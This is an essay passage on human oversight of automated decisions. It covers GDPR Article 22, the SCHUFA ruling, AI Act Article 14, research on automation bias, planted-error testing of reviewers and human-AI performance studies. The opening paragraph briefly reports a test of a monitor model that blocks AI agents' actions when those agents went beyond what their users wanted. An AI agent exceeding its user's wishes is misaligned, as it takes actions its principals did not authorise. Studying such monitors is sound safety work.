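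Anthropic has since offered an intermediate option, in which another model screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company tested this on cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and measured how many the screening model missed. Researchers could usefully run the same test on people. They could show users a mix of ordinary and known harmful requests in a safe copy of their working environment, and compare how many harmful actions users stopped when approving each step and when watching and interrupting.

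## Human review as a legal safeguard, and what makes reviewers ask questions

Many laws let a public body or company use an algorithm for important decisions as long as a person reviews the output. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that no human has taken, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build systems that humans can oversee. Both rules depend on reviewers who can recognise a bad output and are willing to reject it.

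### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

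The rule's weak point is the word "solely", because a company could try to escape the rule by paying somebody to click "refuse" whenever the software recommends refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its customers made the actual decisions. On that view, nobody owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

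In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another send the letter. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was poor. The ruling makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

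The ruling makes deference legally important because it looks at how banks use a score, not just whether an employee signed the refusal. It doesn't settle how much a bank must rely on a score to be relying on it "strongly". A bank that refuses 70% of applicants with poor scores might or might not qualify. The ruling would also seem to treat a bank whose staff check scores carefully and find nearly all of them sound like one that follows them without checking. That is probably acceptable, since the main effect is to give applicants an explanation and a way to object.

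The law is less clear when the same authority calculates the score and employs the official who acts on it. That authority has all the information, so the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise, and the question is whether the official's involvement is real. European guidance says that review must be more than a token gesture. Some guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the system too often, but an agency could pass that test by overruling a few outputs at random.

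Article 22 may change. A package of amendments to EU digital law included a proposal to weaken it, but EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states omitted the proposal. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), governments agreed their position on the package in October, but that position is not yet law.

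### A duty to enable awareness

The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers (the companies that develop AI systems) to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this check on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

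These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If OxRec counts as high-risk, the Dutch probation service could therefore use it for almost four more years without meeting Article 14. The regulation also softened a general duty on AI literacy, so that organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI rather than ensure that staff know enough.

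In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that the act names only automation bias, since overseers are probably subject to others. Their main criticism is that the duty to enable awareness of this bias falls on the wrong party, the provider. The bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, and workload, motivation and management contribute to it as well as design. That organisation does have its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

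The awareness duty is also hard to enforce. To show that an overseer was biased, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased one would have decided, but many decisions have no agreed right answer. A provider might comply by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the act should refer to current research on automation bias, and they ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself and not just awareness of it. A standard that required a test with real users would be easier to enforce, because the provider would have results to give the regulator.

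### Rules that rest on an untested ability

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on race and risk scores with Yiling Chen, makes a broader objection. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts that call for human review of government algorithms, and sorted them into three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
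|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | A reviewer in name only is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" review | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual components are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

The 41 documents are not 41 separate laws. Ten of the 14 that stress discretion concern controversial American risk tools, and some come from the tools' developers. But this fits Green's argument that a promise of human review helps to sell a tool that people would otherwise question. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

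Green sees two flaws in policies that rely on human review. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most of the evidence contradicts, and they make faulty systems look safe enough to use. His clearest example is the Loomis ruling, which accepted a COMPAS score because it had supposedly made no difference to the sentence. Green points out that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a decision.

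He also explains why better training or design may not be enough. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Staff may also lose the skills they need to do this. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The study was not randomised, so other changes may explain some of the fall.

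Green would require an agency to show in a written report, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy. Some uses would be banned, and decisions that need a lot of individual discretion would normally stay with people. If the agency relied on human review, it would need evidence that the review works, first from quick experiments on members of the public and then from tests with the staff who would do the reviewing. The agency would then publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in a similar way. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

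One reply is that Green's reading of the evidence is too pessimistic. He acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, but gives this much less weight than he gives the studies of judges. If some reviewers succeed because they have the original information and time to use it, a law could require that reviewers have both.

Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several others, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and slowing a process down. A claimant who wants someone to hear why she missed a deadline may benefit from a human reviewer even if the reviewer is worse than the software at predicting fraud. But the three scholars also criticise laws that call for a human without specifying the role, which supports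 part of Green's complaint.

Green's default can also leave bad human decisions in place. An agency that can't prove its reviewers are effective would normally keep deciding without the algorithm, even if nobody has tested how well it does so. Green does say that an agency that leaves an algorithm out can still make other changes. His proposal also needs a forum that can assess the evidence. A city council that receives a report on a laboratory experiment has to judge whether the experiment resembles the real job, and New York's consumer department struggled even with audits that companies had already published.

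I would expect an agency to find the first stage of the proposal easier than it sounds.

 A few hundred online volunteers and some planted mistakes would reveal the worst failures of review before any member of the public was affected.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure may still have to answer for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

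Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it despite opposition.

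The officers were partly to blame, and Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But a forum that examines only the officers will never ask the chief why he kept a system with that record. A forum should find out how much information and time the reviewer had, and whether she could realistically have refused.

Elish's point seems to conflict with the earlier finding that fear of blame makes officials accept outputs. If reviewers are also blamed for accepting bad outputs, they should be more willing to object. Timing probably explains the apparent conflict. An override attracts attention immediately, while an acceptance usually goes unnoticed unless the case becomes a scandal, by which time the reviewer is on record as having accepted the output.

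### Making people answer for accuracy

The prospect of blame can reduce automation bias if people are answerable for the right thing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used their flight simulator again and told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Students who were answerable for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, showed less automation bias than the other students.

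Professional pilots were harder to influence. Telling them that they would be accountable made no clear difference in the simulated flights with the false engine fire. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Telling professionals that they are accountable may add little if they already expect to answer for their work.

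Students in the successful experiment were held accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, whereas the Polish counsellors and British immigration officials had to explain themselves only when they disagreed with the software. An agency could correct this by also asking officials to explain a random sample of the outputs they accept. If it sampled one in 20 and each explanation took five minutes, an official with 40 cases a day would spend about ten extra minutes a day writing explanations.

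### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Depending on the group, participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or click to request it.

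Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing only a suggestion and an explanation, but did not eliminate it. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the staff in an office who most need to improve might improve the least.

An invented example shows both the benefit and the cost of judging first. Suppose an official is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases, the system is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated:

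| Per 100 cases | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official's first judgement right | 72 | 8 |
| Official's first judgement wrong | 18 | 2 |

The official and the system disagree in 26 cases, which include eight of the system's ten errors. Checking disagreements is therefore a much better way to find errors than waiting for the official to notice something odd. But the system is right in the other 18 cases. If the official always keeps her first judgement, her accuracy is 80%, worse than the system's. To do better than the system, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, so she needs time to look at them again.

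In practice, people and models often make the same mistakes, so fewer errors would show up as disagreements. The larger drawback is that an official who judges every case herself saves little time by having the system. An agency could instead hide the system's advice in a random tenth of cases. This would show how well its staff judge cases without the advice, but would do little to protect people in the other nine tenths.

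### Explanations and training

Policies that call for meaningful review often recommend explaining outputs to the reviewer. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better, and some in which explanations increased trust in wrong predictions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

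Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Their participants solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. This fits the experiments on deference, where people did best when contrary evidence was easy to find. An official reading an AI summary of a long file might therefore find a link from each claim to the relevant page more useful than a paragraph on the model's reasoning. The links would not help her find a document the summary left out.

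In another simulator experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues taught some students about automation bias and the errors it causes. These students followed fewer wrong instructions from the aid than untrained students did, but missed just as many events that it failed to announce. Awareness, the one remedy that Article 14 names, may therefore work better against bad advice than against missing alerts. The experiment also found that pairs were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error. This casts doubt on the AI Act's two-person check, although the act requires the two people to verify a match separately, and the students worked together.

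A 2025 trial suggests that faulty AI advice can still considerably worsen doctors' diagnoses after general AI training. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. All diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. These doctors averaged about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger fall.

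### Planting errors to measure vigilance

Airports have long tested their screeners by using software to insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a screener misses one, the software alerts her. The airport learns what share of these fictional weapons she catches, which it could never learn from real weapons because they are so rare.

An agency could plant wrong outputs in the same way. Because it knows which ones it planted, it can calculate the catch rate directly, without paying an examiner to decide old cases again. If staff catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. At ten minutes a case, the test would take about 17 hours of staff time. The agency would also have to make sure no planted error reached a member of the public.

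Planting errors may also make reviewers more vigilant, since people tend to miss what they rarely see. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a system makes ten errors in 1,000 outputs and the agency adds 40 wrong outputs, the share of wrong outputs rises from 1% to almost 5%, which may make staff more alert. The agency would need to keep planting errors, because the catch rate measured during planting would overstate how well staff do after it stops.

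The result also depends on which kinds of error the agency plants. Reviewers might catch every score that contradicts the first page of a file and still miss a fault like OxRec's, where each score may have looked reasonable on its own. Punishing individual reviewers based on the results would be unfair, because five or ten planted cases are too few to judge one person. Pooling the results across an office gives a fairer test of the conditions that management has created.

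### Whether people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence on human review comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. Two comparisons matter:

$$\text{augmentation} = \text{together} - \text{people alone}$$

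$$\text{synergy} = \text{together} - \max(\text{people alone},\ \text{AI alone})$$

If people are right 70% of the time, the AI 80% and the two together 76%, augmentation is 6 points, the improvement over people working alone. Synergy is −4 points because the combined result is worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI typically did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 (both figures are adjusted for small samples). The combinations fell short mainly in tasks that involved a decision, and did relatively better when people were creating something, such as a text or an image. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

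In these experiments, people and AI together usually beat either alone when people were better at the task, but adding people usually reduced accuracy when the AI was better. Agencies tend to buy systems that predict better than their staff, which is when review is most likely to do harm. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and newer models outperform people at more tasks.

These experiments support Green's claim that reviewers usually don't improve on a good algorithm. They also complicate his proposal, because one of his tests is whether an algorithm improves human decisions, and the average system tested would have passed. If the law or ordinary decency requires a human to decide, the relevant comparison is with people deciding alone. But an agency that says its staff correct the system's errors is claiming synergy, so it needs evidence that staff and system together do better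 than either alone.

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, shows that researchers can test a whole arrangement of AI and human reviewers on real cases. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each set of images, or to screening in which an AI system first rated the risk. One radiologist then read most of the images with the AI's help, and two read those with the highest risk. Results published in 2025 showed that the AI arrangement found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Further results in 2026 showed that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group, so the fewer readings had not led to more missed cancers.

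MASAI's designers used the AI partly to decide which images a second radiologist should read, rather than having a radiologist double-check a finished verdict on every image. The trial doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, and few public bodies could run one as large. Missed cancers also usually come to light, whereas mistakes in courts and benefits offices often do not.
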